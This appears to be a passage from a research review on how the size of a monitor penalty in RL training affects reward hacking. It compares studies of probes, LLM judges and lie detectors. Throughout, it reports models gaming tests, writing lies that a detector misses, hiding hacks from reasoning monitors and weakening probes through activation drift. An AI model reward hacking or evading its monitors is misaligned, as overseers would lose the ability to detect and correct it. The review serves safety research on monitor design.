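| Probe, standard threshold | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 1 | 0.26 |
| Probe, standard threshold | 2 | 0.52 |
| Probe, loose threshold | 1 | 1.08 |

The estimate for the judge fits the range of 0 to 0.15 that the researchers report for judges. They considered that range too narrow for further analysis.

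At the model's starting rate of hacking, the first 20 steps would contain only about five attempted hacks among 5,120 responses. Nearly every early flag is therefore a false positive, and dominance mostly measures how heavily the penalty falls on honest work. Dominance depends on the detection rate only indirectly, because a looser threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

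### Less hacking, but more drift

Greater dominance correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, in the probe runs, with more representation drift (−0.24). The drift correlation is negative because the probe's scores for the same text fell further under stronger monitoring. Both correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor must change the reward enough to suppress hacking, but that if it dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Based on the squared correlations, dominance accounts for about 42% of the variation in hacking but only 6% of the variation in drift. The ten runs of each set-up also have nearly the same dominance, so they provide less independent evidence about its effect than their number suggests.

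A larger penalty could affect drift more than the weak correlation between them suggests. In the runs that Wong and colleagues examined, drift began after hacking had taken over, so a penalty that prevents hacking may also prevent some drift. That could hide a stronger effect in the runs that still end in hacking. But drift also occurred in some runs without hacking, so counting hacked runs isn't enough to separate the two effects.

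Drift also measures only changes in the activations, so it can stay at zero while the model learns to write hacks that the probe misses. The correlation therefore doesn't show whether a larger penalty encourages the model to disguise hacks in its responses.

Neither correlation isolates the effect of penalty size. In the estimates above, dominance increases fourfold from the smallest penalty to the largest, but about 50-fold from the strict threshold to the loose one. Much of the apparent benefit of a stronger monitor could come from catching more hacks, or from false flags that slow down all learning. The form of the penalty also varied.

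The count of hacked runs also includes runs that collapsed into useless answers, which were most common under the largest proportional penalty. The correlation of −0.65 may therefore understate how well strong monitoring suppressed hacking itself. All of these results come from one four-billion-parameter model. Wong and colleagues suggest that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways during training and that probes for them may be harder to train.

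### Why the light penalties failed

When the penalty was half the task reward, it did not reduce hacking. An undisguised hack still earned more reward than an honest attempt, so the model did not have to evade the probe to gain from hacking.

The next table compares the two at each penalty size, with the real probe and with a perfect detector. Wong and colleagues do not report these values, which are calculated from the rewards and error rates in their paper. The calculation assumes a fixed penalty and a model that solves 20% of problems, as Qwen3-4B did at the start.

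| Relative penalty | Open hack, real probe | Honest attempt, real probe | Open hack, perfect detector | Honest attempt, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 0.96 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 | −2.50 | 1.10 |

When the penalty is half the task reward, hacking earns more reward than honest work unless the model can solve more than half of the problems. This is true even if the detector catches every hack and never flags honest work. A better probe would not have fixed this because the penalty was too small.

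When the penalty equals the task reward, a perfect detector would give honest work a higher reward than hacking, but with the real probe, hacking still gets a much higher reward. With that probe, the penalty must exceed about 1.9 times the task reward before honest work gets the higher reward, and only the largest penalty in the sweep is that high.

Even then, honest work earns only 0.08 more reward than hacking. If the probe's detection rate fell from 51% to below 49.6%, hacking would earn more again. Such a small fall is plausible, because models trained against the probe first came to favour hacks it already missed. Judges declined much more than that. In the first three runs with the usual judge, its accuracy dropped by 43% over training.

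The table below gives the success rate that a problem must exceed before honest work pays better than an open hack.

| Relative penalty | Real probe | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 50% |
| 1 | 59% | 0% |
| 2 | 17% | 0% |

On problems the model never solves, the real probe would need a penalty of about 2.4 times the task reward to deter the model from replacing the test function, which is larger than any penalty in the sweep. Responses that attempt the problem and also replace the test function are even harder to deter. If the probe flags them at its usual rates, their average reward at the largest penalty is 0.94, compared with 0.52 for an honest attempt.

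The formula therefore explains the failure at half weight and the general improvement as the penalty grew. It can't predict how many of the ten runs at each penalty size would end in hacking, since that also depends on when the model first finds the flaw and on how GRPO scales the rewards. The sweep also provides little evidence about penalties well above the threshold, because even the largest barely reached it. We need experiments with larger penalties or more accurate detectors to see what happens there.

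### Penalties of ten times the task reward

Jiang and colleagues tested relative penalties up to 10. At 10, only about 3% of passing solutions were cheats. Their monitor also stayed accurate, as measured by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen cheat higher than a randomly chosen honest solution. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For one version of their monitor, the AUC on the trained models' own passing solutions was 0.95 late in the original 120 steps and 0.98 in the last third of runs that continued to step 360.

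A stronger KL term does not seem to explain why these results differ from the coding runs of Wong and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues usually used a KL weight of 0.1, a hundred times as large, but cheating stayed at 2.8% of passing solutions when they trained eight models with a weight of 0.0001. The penalty evidently did not need a strong KL term to work in their environment.

The data used to fit the monitor may be a better explanation. Jiang and colleagues used shortcuts that the same model had taken in the same kind of task, whereas Wong and colleagues fit their standard probe on deception and sycophancy unrelated to code. At a 1% false-positive rate, Jiang and colleagues' monitor caught about 92% of shortcuts on new problems.

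The amount of training also differed. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight attempts at one problem per step, or 960 attempts in 120 steps. Wong and colleagues sampled 102,400 responses in a coding run. A rare disguise had about a hundred times as many chances to appear in the longer run, so the larger penalty might not keep working under training on that scale.

The results near a relative penalty of 2, where the two sweeps overlap, are less certain than they appear. For a comparison probe, one table in Jiang and colleagues' paper gives a cheating share of 15.5% over eight runs, while another gives 2.8% over four. For their own monitor, the corresponding figures are 2.4% and 4.0%. The main contrast, between penalties of 1 or less and a penalty of 10, doesn't depend on these results.

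One result at a relative penalty of 0.5 contradicts the simple arithmetic. Jiang and colleagues' own monitor gave cheats an average score of 0.88, compared with 0.69 from the comparison probe, so it penalized them more. Yet 81% of passing solutions were cheats under their monitor and only 53% under the comparison probe. Cheating still earned a net reward under both, so the arithmetic correctly predicts that it would persist, but not that the monitor with the heavier penalty would do worse. Jiang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

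The comparison probe reads the model's activations after the model receives a fixed question about whether it responded truthfully. Jiang and colleagues also used this kind of probe in a simpler coding task, with a four-billion-parameter model and a penalty ten times the task reward. The model saw one test for each problem and the rest were hidden. Without the penalty, seven of ten runs ended in hacking, two ended in models that passed no tests, and one met the criteria for honesty but fully solved no problems. With the penalty, seven runs ended honestly and one collapsed, but two still ended in hacking, so even a penalty this large didn't guarantee honest work. The average share of problems solved on all tests rose from about 1% without the penalty to 29% with it.

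### How a large penalty can end up favouring cheats

With a proportional penalty, a cheat's advantage over an honest failure depends on the gap between their monitor scores. The cheat earns more whenever:

cheat's score − honest failure's score < *R*/*P*

At a relative penalty of 1, cheating gets more reward than failing whenever the gap is below 1, which is true of almost every cheat. The gap must be below 0.5 at a relative penalty of 2, and below 0.1 at 10. A larger penalty therefore requires a more thorough disguise, but a model that produces one can still get the full task reward with little deducted.

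Jiang and colleagues saw a case like this when they replaced their monitor with a simple text classifier that scored the words in the finished files. The relative penalty was again 10. For the first 120 steps, cheats made up only 4.7% of passing solutions on held-out problems, compared with 85% without a penalty. But in the runs that continued, cheats made up 46% of passing solutions in training between steps 121 and 240.

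By then the classifier was performing worse than chance. Its AUC on the models' own passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually gave honest solutions higher scores than shortcuts. It scored 339 of 344 shortcuts below 0.5. The activation monitor, which was not used to train these models, flagged 96% of the same shortcuts.

An AUC of 0.14 corresponds to the case in the three-option model where a larger penalty favours disguise. Multiplying the penalty by ten again would generally reduce the reward for honest solutions more than the reward for disguised cheats. The classifier's AUC wasn't this low at the start, so a test before training would not have revealed the problem.

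Most of the surviving cheats came from a few runs, so the averages are uncertain. The 95% interval for the classifier's late AUC runs from 0.08 to 0.78. On held-out problems, the cheating share averaged 20%, with an interval from 0.5% to 48%. Some runs clearly learned to evade the classifier, but a developer who trained only one model might not have seen this.

Text-based detectors didn't always fail. Another simple classifier, which used 22 features of the code and tests, held cheating to 1.2% of passing solutions between steps 140 and 240. Its AUC on the models' own solutions was 0.98. Both classifiers imposed the same maximum penalty and read only the finished files, so the difference came from how easily the model could lower each classifier's score while still using the shortcut.

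### Lies that pay only if the detector misses them

An earlier study, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), separates evasion from weak penalties more clearly by keeping the rewards constant and varying how many lies the detector caught. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant about sensitive information it has. Each conversation comes with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts the information.

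They trained a lie detector on 5% of the data. It was a simple classifier that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They then gave the answers in the remaining training data the following rewards:

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Truth | 1 |
| Lie that the detector misses | 2 |
| Lie that the detector catches | −1 |

The rewards represent a cheap reviewer who prefers a lie when they don't recognize it as one, and a more expensive reviewer who checks every flagged answer. Because the second reviewer clears truthful answers, false flags don't reduce the model's reward.

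Cundy and Gleave used the rewards to simulate which answer in each pair a reviewer would choose, then trained a reward model to predict those choices. They used GRPO to train the language model against that reward model, so the detector didn't score answers during reinforcement learning. Changes in the language model's activations alone couldn't affect the reward, so any evasion had to come from what it wrote.

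An undetected lie earns 2 and a caught lie earns 3 less, so the penalty is 1.5 times the reward for a successful lie. If the model can't influence the detector, and the detector catches a share *q* of lies, a lie earns 2 − 3*q* on average. Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns less on average whenever *q* exceeds one third. The lowest detection rate in the study, about 35%, was just above this threshold, and most were well above it.

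Cundy and Gleave give detailed results for three trained models, each tested on 100 prompts. One was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of answers rather than from answers the model writes during training. The table also shows the average reward for an undisguised lie.

| Training method | Detection rate | Average reward for an open lie | Lies after training |
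|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

In all three cases, telling the truth earned more reward than an open lie, so a weak penalty can't explain why the model in the first row still lied almost all the time. It had learned to write lies that the detector seldom caught. The half-weight runs of Wong and colleagues did fail because the penalty was too weak, since open hacking still earned more reward than not hacking.

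Across the GRPO runs, the outcome changed abruptly with the detection rate. More than 85% of answers were deceptive when the rate was below about 70% to 75%, while rates above 90% led to mostly honest models. In an appendix, the change is nearer 60%, so the exact point is uncertain, but even 60% is far above the break-even rate of one third.

### Why the detection rate mattered so much

A higher detection rate lowers the reward for open lies, which were already not worth telling. It also leaves fewer undetected lies from which the reward model can learn what a successful lie looks like. Out of 100 lies in the data, a detector that catches 57% misses 43, while one that catches 95% misses 5. With so few examples, the reward model may give nearly all lies a low reward, in which case disguising a lie would not increase the language model's reward.

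A second reward model supports this explanation. Cundy and Gleave trained it on the exact rewards instead of the simulated choices, so it could learn more accurately which lies the detector missed. This made evasion easier to learn, and the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before training produced honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model in the same appendix.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation. When the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of missed lies that the second reward model recognised rose from about 35% to 55%. The trained model's deception rate rose from around 25% to 90%, which seems too much for that change alone to explain.

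Cundy and Gleave suggest that false flags also gave the reward model useful information about the detector. In a version of the procedure where no reviewer checked the flags, a truthful answer earned −1 if the detector flagged it. Results were similar at detection rates from 50% to 90%, but deception rose again above 90%, where false flags became common. The average rewards should still have strongly favored honesty there. For example, if the detector catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 10% of truthful answers, an open lie earns about −1 on average and the truth earns 0.8. Cundy and Gleave call these results preliminary, and one trained model accounted for much of the rise.

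### Would a larger penalty have prevented the lies?

Cundy and Gleave did not vary the penalty. In the three-option model, if disguising a lie doesn't reduce the reward and false flags carry no penalty, the truth gets a higher expected reward than a disguised lie when the penalty exceeds 1 divided by the fraction of disguised lies the detector catches. If the detector catches 10% of disguised lies, the penalty must exceed 10, whereas the study used 3. If it catches 2%, the penalty must exceed 50.

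The simulated choices would have limited the effect of even those penalties. The probability that a reviewer chooses a caught lie over the truth depends on the difference between their rewards. With the study's rewards, the formula gives about 12%, although the paper states 5%. Doubling the penalty to 6 would lower this to 0.7%, and a penalty of 10 to about 0.01%. The reviewer would then almost never choose a caught lie, so increasing the penalty further would barely change the training data. A larger penalty wouldn't change the 73% chance that the reviewer chooses a missed lie over the truth.

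The KL term had a clearer effect. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave increased the KL weight. At weights below 0.05, around 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. The KL weight mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies. Since the starting model was mostly honest, a strong KL term kept the trained model close to honest behaviour when the detector alone was not enough to prevent lying.

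DPO also limited evasion, with deception rates below 25% at realistic detection rates. It used the same conversations and simulated choices as GRPO, but it could not try new answers and reinforce those that earned the most reward. This result fits the idea that a model has to produce a disguise before training can make it common. The gap between the two methods is probably too large to come only from GRPO being the stronger training method.

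The study used one dataset and trained as few as two models for some settings. Models with one and three billion parameters also became mostly honest when the detection rate was above 90%, but the results at lower rates varied too much to show whether model size mattered. The task also made deception unusually easy to learn, since every question had a convenient lie and the reward did not measure whether the answer was otherwise useful. The detection rate below which models learn evasion instead of honesty could be quite different for code.

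## What does a large penalty cost honest work?

False flags reduce the average reward for an honest attempt by *fP*, the false-flag rate times the penalty, whether or not the model ever misbehaves. In the worked example with disguise, honest work became the best option only when the penalty reached 8.75. If the monitor falsely flags 10% of honest attempts, a penalty of that size takes an average of 0.875 from each one, which is five sixths of the 1.05 it earns in task reward.

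The burden matters most on hard problems. A useless answer that never draws a flag earns no task reward and incurs no penalty, so an honest attempt earns more only if *sR* is greater than *fP*. At a penalty of 8.75, the model has to solve a problem more than 29% of the time for trying to earn more than giving up. At a penalty of 3.0, equal to the task reward, the threshold is 10%. On problems that the model never solves, giving up earns more at any penalty. This discourages learning, because a model has to keep attempting hard problems to find its first successes.

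### The innocent parts of a penalised response

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. If the monitor flags a program that contains a real attempt at the problem but also replaces the test function, training discourages the attempt along with the hack.

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) measured this kind of side effect on mathematics problems, without a monitor. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, kept the questions with both right and wrong answers, and applied a single GRPO update to a fresh copy of the model for each question. On some questions, the update barely raised the probability of the correct answers or even lowered it. When the researchers removed the downward pushes on wrong answers, the probability of the correct answers rose much more,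 several times as much on many questions. The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong answer was nearly right, or where the model had the right answer but used the wrong format.

Downward pushes are also useful. In one comparison by Deng and colleagues, training on the upward pushes alone reduced average performance by 1.3%, so they recommend weakening the downward push only on the tokens that do the damage. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools. It also identifies two causes of the damage: similarity between right and wrong responses, and wrong responses that the model was unlikely to write.

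A correct program that the monitor flags by mistake is an extreme case, because it may be almost identical to correct programs that the monitor doesn't flag. Suppose that 4 of 16 programs in the coding environment are correct and the monitor flags one of them. At a penalty of 3, the flagged program has an advantage of −0.48, the same as a wrong program. At a penalty of 6, its advantage is −2.32. If the penalty is above 12, which is four times the task reward, the push against the flagged program outweighs the combined push towards the other three correct ones. If all four share most of their code, a single false flag could then make the correct solution less likely.

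### Runs that ended in useless answers

Wong and colleagues counted 12 collapsed runs among their 670, and 2 of the 12 involved no monitor problem. Those two used a denser task reward that gave credit for each test passed, and their responses grew until they hit the length limit. One of the two used a version of the environment without the flaw.

Four of the other ten collapses happened in one set-up, which used a proportional penalty at twice the correctness reward. That set-up had only ten runs, so its 40% collapse rate is imprecise, but the risk there was clearly much higher than the overall rate of under 2%.

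Wong and colleagues trace the problem to the size of the average penalty. At this weight, the monitor subtracted close to 3.0 from the average response at the start of training, which is about the reward for a correct program. This implies that the average score was around 0.5, even though almost all the responses were honest. A fixed penalty equal to the weight, applied only above the standard threshold, would have subtracted only about 0.58 from the average honest response, because fewer than one in ten honest responses score above the threshold on the probe.

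The harm comes from differences in probe score, since an equal deduction from every response would cancel out. At a penalty of 6.0, lowering the score by 0.5 adds as much reward as solving the problem. One program from a collapsed run returned its input and scored 0.03. An honest attempt that scores 0.5 would have to succeed about 94% of the time to earn more on average than that program. With half the penalty, it would have to succeed 47% of the time, still more than twice the model's starting rate.

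In the run that Wong and colleagues describe in most detail, nearly all the flagged responses were false positives. The penalties pushed most rewards in many groups below zero. A few useless responses escaped the penalty and so earned more than penalised wrong answers, and training reinforced them. Around step 250, correct answers and penalties both fell to zero, and only the 0.5 reward for code that compiles remained. With all rewards equal, the training signal would not lead the model back to the task. In other collapsed runs, the model ended up producing blank space or garbled text.

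The collapsed probe runs also had an average representation drift of −0.62, compared with −0.24 in ordinary runs with the standard probe. The models had therefore done more than switch to answers the original probe would have classified as harmless.

### Why a collapse can look like progress

A similar problem arises when developers penalise factual errors. Under a common scoring rule, a model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses a fixed amount for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, the model scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above 82%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that training can instead drift towards a model that declines every question.

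The drift happens only if answering every question would lose reward on average. Declining more often then raises the average reward from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve appears to improve while the model answers fewer questions. The model also stops answering questions it could get right, because the decision to answer depends partly on settings shared between questions. In the theory, a model with a separate setting for each question would not collapse.

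The KL term offers little protection. Che and colleagues show that its pull towards answering weakens by the same factor as the reward signal when answers become rare. Within ten training steps, their 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a seven-billion-parameter model eventually recovered. Their proof covers a simplified class of models that excludes standard language models, so the experiments are the better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

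An honest attempt under an imperfect monitor is a similar gamble, except that the alternative is a useless answer instead of declining. The attempt earns *sR* and loses *fP* on average. The theory suggests that if a penalty makes honest attempts a net loss across the whole training set, it could suppress them even on easy problems, where they still gain reward on average. It also suggests that a rising total reward is poor evidence that a penalty is working.

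Penalties on other features of a response can do similar damage. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes how penalizing long answers under GRPO can cause a sudden, severe drop in both answer length and accuracy.

### What ten times the task reward did to honest work

Jiang and colleagues' coding experiments at first suggest that a large penalty helps honest work. For their own monitor and the comparison probe, the table shows honest passes as a share of all attempts and cheats as a share of passing solutions. All figures come from held-out problems during the first 120 steps.

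| Relative penalty and training problems | Cheats, own monitor | Honest passes, own monitor | Cheats, comparison probe | Honest passes, comparison probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, some wrong tests | 81.3% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 17.3% |
| 1, some wrong tests | 29.8% | 23.1% | 38.8% | 20.7% |
| 10, some wrong tests | 2.7% | 27.4% | 4.4% | 28.5% |
| 2, correct tests only | 2.4% | 28.7% | 15.5% | 29.2% |
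| 10, correct tests only | 4.7% | 28.7% | 3.8% | 26.7% |

Without a penalty, about 8% of attempts passed honestly in either setting. The stronger penalties more than tripled that share, because models that stopped taking shortcuts solved more problems properly. But an honest pass isn't always a correct program. Under the stronger penalties, about 16% to 18% of all attempts both passed honestly and passed a hidden set of tests.

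Raising the penalty from 2 to 10 did not clearly increase honest passes. The larger penalty's drawback appeared only when Jiang and colleagues trained for longer. They continued ten pairs of runs with correct tests and a relative penalty of 10, and checked each model on 60 held-out problems.

| Training step | Honest passes, own monitor | Honest passes, comparison probe | Empty answers, own monitor | Empty answers, comparison probe |
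|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3% | 18.5% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 7.2% | 17% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 2.2% | 21% | 90% |

At step 360, seven of the ten models trained with the comparison probe no longer solved any problems honestly, and most of them had stopped writing code. The two penalties were equally successful at preventing cheating, since no passing solution in either group was a cheat.

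Individual runs were also unstable, which the averages don't show. One model trained with the monitor of Jiang and colleagues gave only empty answers at step 120 but was solving 17% of problems by step 240. Another, trained with the comparison probe, seemed to recover by step 240 but gave only empty answers at step 360. A single check partway through training could have made a run look better or worse than it later turned out.

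Between steps 61 and 120, the comparison probe's penalty on honest passing solutions averaged 1.99, about twice the reward for passing. The penalty from Jiang and colleagues' monitor averaged 0.05. A standard false-positive rate would hardly have revealed the problem, because only 2.9% of honest passing solutions scored 0.5 or more on the comparison probe. A fixed penalty applied at that threshold would have averaged 0.29. The proportional penalty averaged nearly seven times as much because it also counted the many modest scores.

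The probe's ranking accuracy did not reveal the problem either. Its AUC on the models' own passing solutions was still 0.93 late in training. AUC can stay high even when honest solutions score high enough for the penalty to cancel their task reward, as long as cheats still score higher.

Jiang and colleagues describe the empty answers as consistent with a penalty on honest code that exceeds the reward for passing. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because in runs with a much weaker KL term, the comparison probe also came to penalize honest solutions by about 2.0, yet those models still passed honestly in 23.6% of attempts between steps 140 and 240. The outcome also depends on the penalty for other kinds of response and on whether the model produces empty answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

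### A free allowance for low scores

One way to reduce the burden is to charge nothing for low scores. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of the comparison probe's penalty with a free allowance up to a score of 0.5:

penalty = *P* × max(0, score − 0.5)

Honest code that scores below 0.5 then receives no penalty, however large *P* is. The next table compares this version with other penalties at a weight of 10, using averages over steps 260 to 360.

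| Penalty | Runs | Honest passes | Cheats among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison probe, plain | 8 | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Comparison probe, free allowance | 6 | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Comparison probe, rescaled within each group | 3 | 2.7% | 0.0% |
| Comparison probe, refitted on fuller labels | 11 | 26.2% | 0.5% |
| Monitor of Jiang and colleagues | 10 | 24.3% | 0.6% |

The free allowance nearly tripled honest passes, but the share of passes that were cheats rose from 0.6% to 5.2%. In 1,000 attempts, that is roughly 171 honest passes and 9 cheats, compared with 62 honest passes and fewer than one cheat under the plain penalty. Many developers would prefer the free allowance if they could remove the cheats later. With so few runs, the difference in cheating could be much smaller or larger. The 95% interval for the share of cheats under the free allowance is 0.2% to 14.1%.

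The formula would predict more cheating with the allowance. Under the plain penalty, a cheat that scores 0.1 loses its whole task reward of 1. With the allowance, a cheat has to score 0.6 to lose that much, and the largest possible penalty falls from 10 to 5. The allowance therefore protects low-scoring cheats as well as honest work. The probe also ranked the models' solutions less accurately late in these runs, with an AUC of 0.78.

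Refitting the probe worked better than changing the formula. The original training labels had missed thousands of attempted shortcuts, many of which failed. With those labels corrected, the same kind of probe and the same penalty of 10 kept honest passes at 26.2% and cheating at 0.5%. The large penalty did harm mainly when the monitor gave honest code substantial scores.

### Where the upper limit lies

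These results imply that a useful penalty has an upper limit as well as the lower limit needed to deter open misbehaviour. With a fixed penalty, honest work earns more reward than a useless answer that the monitor never flags when *P*/*R* is below *s*/*f*. The table gives both limits for a model that solves 20% of problems, using detection and false-positive rates from before training.

| Monitor | Lower limit | Upper limit | Lowest success rate that leaves a usable range |
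|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 1.00 | 2.0 | 11% |
| Judge, Kimi K2.5 | 0.97 | 4.3 | 5% |
| Judge, Qwen3 235B | 1.25 | 5.7 | 5% |
| Probe, strict threshold | 6.56 | 25 | 6% |
| Probe, standard threshold | 1.93 | 2.1 | 19% |
| Probe, loose threshold | 1.66 | 0.5 | 45% |

The last column is *f*/*q*, the success rate at which the two limits meet. If the model solves a problem less often than that, no fixed penalty makes honest work the best option, because any penalty large enough to make misbehaviour worse than honest work also makes giving up better than honest work. At a success rate of 20%, the standard probe has almost no usable range of penalties, and the loose one has none.

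Disguise narrows the range further, to between 8.75 and 10.5 in the worked example, because it raises the lower limit without changing the upper one.

A penalty above the upper limit doesn't always cause a collapse, since the model may find another way to avoid false flags. In one run with the loose probe, Wong and colleagues saw no hacks, although the probe initially flagged about 60% of responses. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the average representation drift was about −0.2. When the researchers tested the probe on known hacks, using the trained model's activations, it caught 48% of them, down from 89% before training. The false flags had led an honest model to weaken the monitor, which would make the monitor less able to catch any later hacks.

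The upper limit on a proportional penalty depends on how much higher honest attempts score on the monitor than useless answers do. The comparison probe of Jiang and colleagues gave honest passing solutions an average score of about 0.2. If an empty answer scores close to zero, any relative penalty above 5 makes even a guaranteed success earn less than writing nothing. Their own monitor gave honest passing solutions an average of about 0.005, so its limit is near 200. A penalty of ten times the task reward was therefore about twice the probe's limit but well within the limit for their own monitor. The limit can also fall during training. At a relative penalty of 2, the comparison probe's average score for honest passing solutions rose from about 0.30 in the middle of training to 0.37 by the end, so a penalty that was safe at the start may become too large.

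## How can one tell whether the misbehaviour stopped or was hidden?

When the average penalty falls towards zero during training, the developer knows only that the monitor is flagging fewer responses. The model may have stopped misbehaving or learned to hide the misbehaviour, and a larger penalty increases the reward advantage of both over misbehaving openly.

Let *m* be the share of responses that misbehave, and *d* the share of those that the monitor flags at that point in training. The overall flag rate is *md* + (1 − *m*)*f*, which rearranges to:

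*m* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

At the start of training, *d* equals *q*. If the model starts to disguise its misbehaviour, *d* falls towards *q_d*, but the flag rate does not reveal the change. The table applies the formula to Wong and colleagues' usual coding judge, which wrongly flags 3.5% of honest responses, when it flags 5% of all responses.

| Detection rate at that moment | Share of responses that misbehave |
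|---|---|
| 67% (as before training) | 2.4% |
| 30% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 6% | 60% |
| 5% | 100% |

The same 5% could mean that the model misbehaves in one response out of 40 or in every response.

### Six runs with the same score

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, found runs at both ends of this range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO for 120 steps on 400 short Python problems. The task reward depended on a single visible test, so a program could earn it by returning the one answer the test expected. Each problem also had two held-out tests that did not affect the reward. Zhou and Tao counted a response as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one held-out test.

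Two of Zhou and Tao's monitors estimated how early in its written reasoning the model had settled on its final answer. In this environment the shortcut is available from the first line, so settling early is suspicious. One monitor measured this at five points in the reasoning and the other at one. Zhou and Tao trained three models against each monitor, changing only the random seed, and sampled 128 responses from each model.

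| Monitor | Median score | Hacks | Passes all tests | Fails the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Five-point, run 1 | 0.0 | 15.6% | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Five-point, run 2 | 0.0 | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| Five-point, run 3 | 0.0 | 88.3% | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| One-point, run 1 | 0.0 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| One-point, run 2 | 0.0 | 13.3% | 30.5% | 56.2% |
| One-point, run 3 | 0.0 | 9.4% | 34.4% | 56.2% |

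All six monitored models had a median score of exactly zero, even though their hacking rates ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. Average scores were no more useful. With the five-point monitor, the averages were between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With the one-point monitor, the model that hacked most had the lowest average, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 for the other two.

One could not have told the runs apart by the penalties in the training logs either, because the average penalty was between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run. Zhou and Tao standardised the scores within each group of eight responses and penalised only those above the group's average. If every response in a group gets the same score, none is penalised, whether that score is high or low. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this rule makes a score near zero easy to reach. The rule also means that their penalty weight of 1.0 is not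 equivalent to a relative penalty (*P*/*R*) of 1.

One ordinary training statistic, the pass rate on the visible test, did differ. It was 91% to 95% for the models that mostly hacked and 44% to 58% for the others. Early in training, from steps 10 to 27, every monitored run had averaged between 47% and 60%. A jump in the pass rate while the monitor flags little or nothing is therefore a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove hidden hacking, because honest learning can also produce a large jump, as it did when DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned competition mathematics.

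With three runs per monitor and one penalty weight, the study shows that both outcomes can have the same score, but not how often each occurs or whether a larger penalty would have changed the balance. The runs with less hacking still had some, and might have changed with more training. Five-point run 3 shifted to hacking only at step 96, so a developer who stopped it at step 90 would have counted it among the runs with less hacking. Chance also affected the results in ways the seed didn't control. The first attempt at one-point run 1 collapsed into useless output, and when Zhou and Tao reran it with the same seed, it ended in hacking.

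The held-out tests can also misclassify programs. An honest program with a bug can pass the visible test and fail a hidden one, and a shortcut that covers enough cases could pass all three. In five-point run 3, 86 of the 113 responses counted as hacks were not the expected shortcut, and Zhou and Tao did not establish what they were. But in five-point run 2, 119 of 120 were the expected shortcut, so bugs can't explain the gap between the two groups.

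### A probe that never worked

Zhou and Tao also trained three models against a probe. All three ended with hacking rates of 95% to 97% and a probe score of about one billionth. The score had been that low since the first recorded step, before the models had learned anything, so it does not show that they learned to disguise the hacking.

The probe was set up incorrectly. Zhou and Tao had validated it on activations from the end of the program, where it separated hacks from honest code better than the other monitors did (AUC 0.775). During training they read it later, after an added question and answer about truthfulness, where it gave almost the same score to everything. The penalty was therefore effectively absent, so the models had nothing to evade. Developers can rule out this kind of failure before training by scoring some known hacks and honest responses in exactly the way the training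 code will.

### A Google run that trained on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a planned shortcut. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) about the effect of training directly on this reasoning. Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

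During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages have different bases, so counts are easier to compare. Suppose the model produced 100 hacks in a set of responses at the start, and hacks grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did. The same number of responses at the end would contain 126 hacks. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46. An observer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while hacking probably increased.

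In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although only two runs were compared. The result shows that training on the reasoning can remove the evidence faster than the behaviour. But the passage Cheng quotes doesn't give the strength of that pressure relative to the task reward (*P*/*R*), so the result can't be used to judge whether weaker pressure would have been safer.

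### A clean run with a weaker monitor

Even if the model has stopped misbehaving, or never started, the monitor may no longer work. The clearest case is the loose-probe run in which Wong and colleagues saw no hacks. As the false flags disappeared, the probe's accuracy on the training data rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. Only when the probe was tested on saved hacks from other runs did they find that its detection rate had fallen from 89% to 48%.

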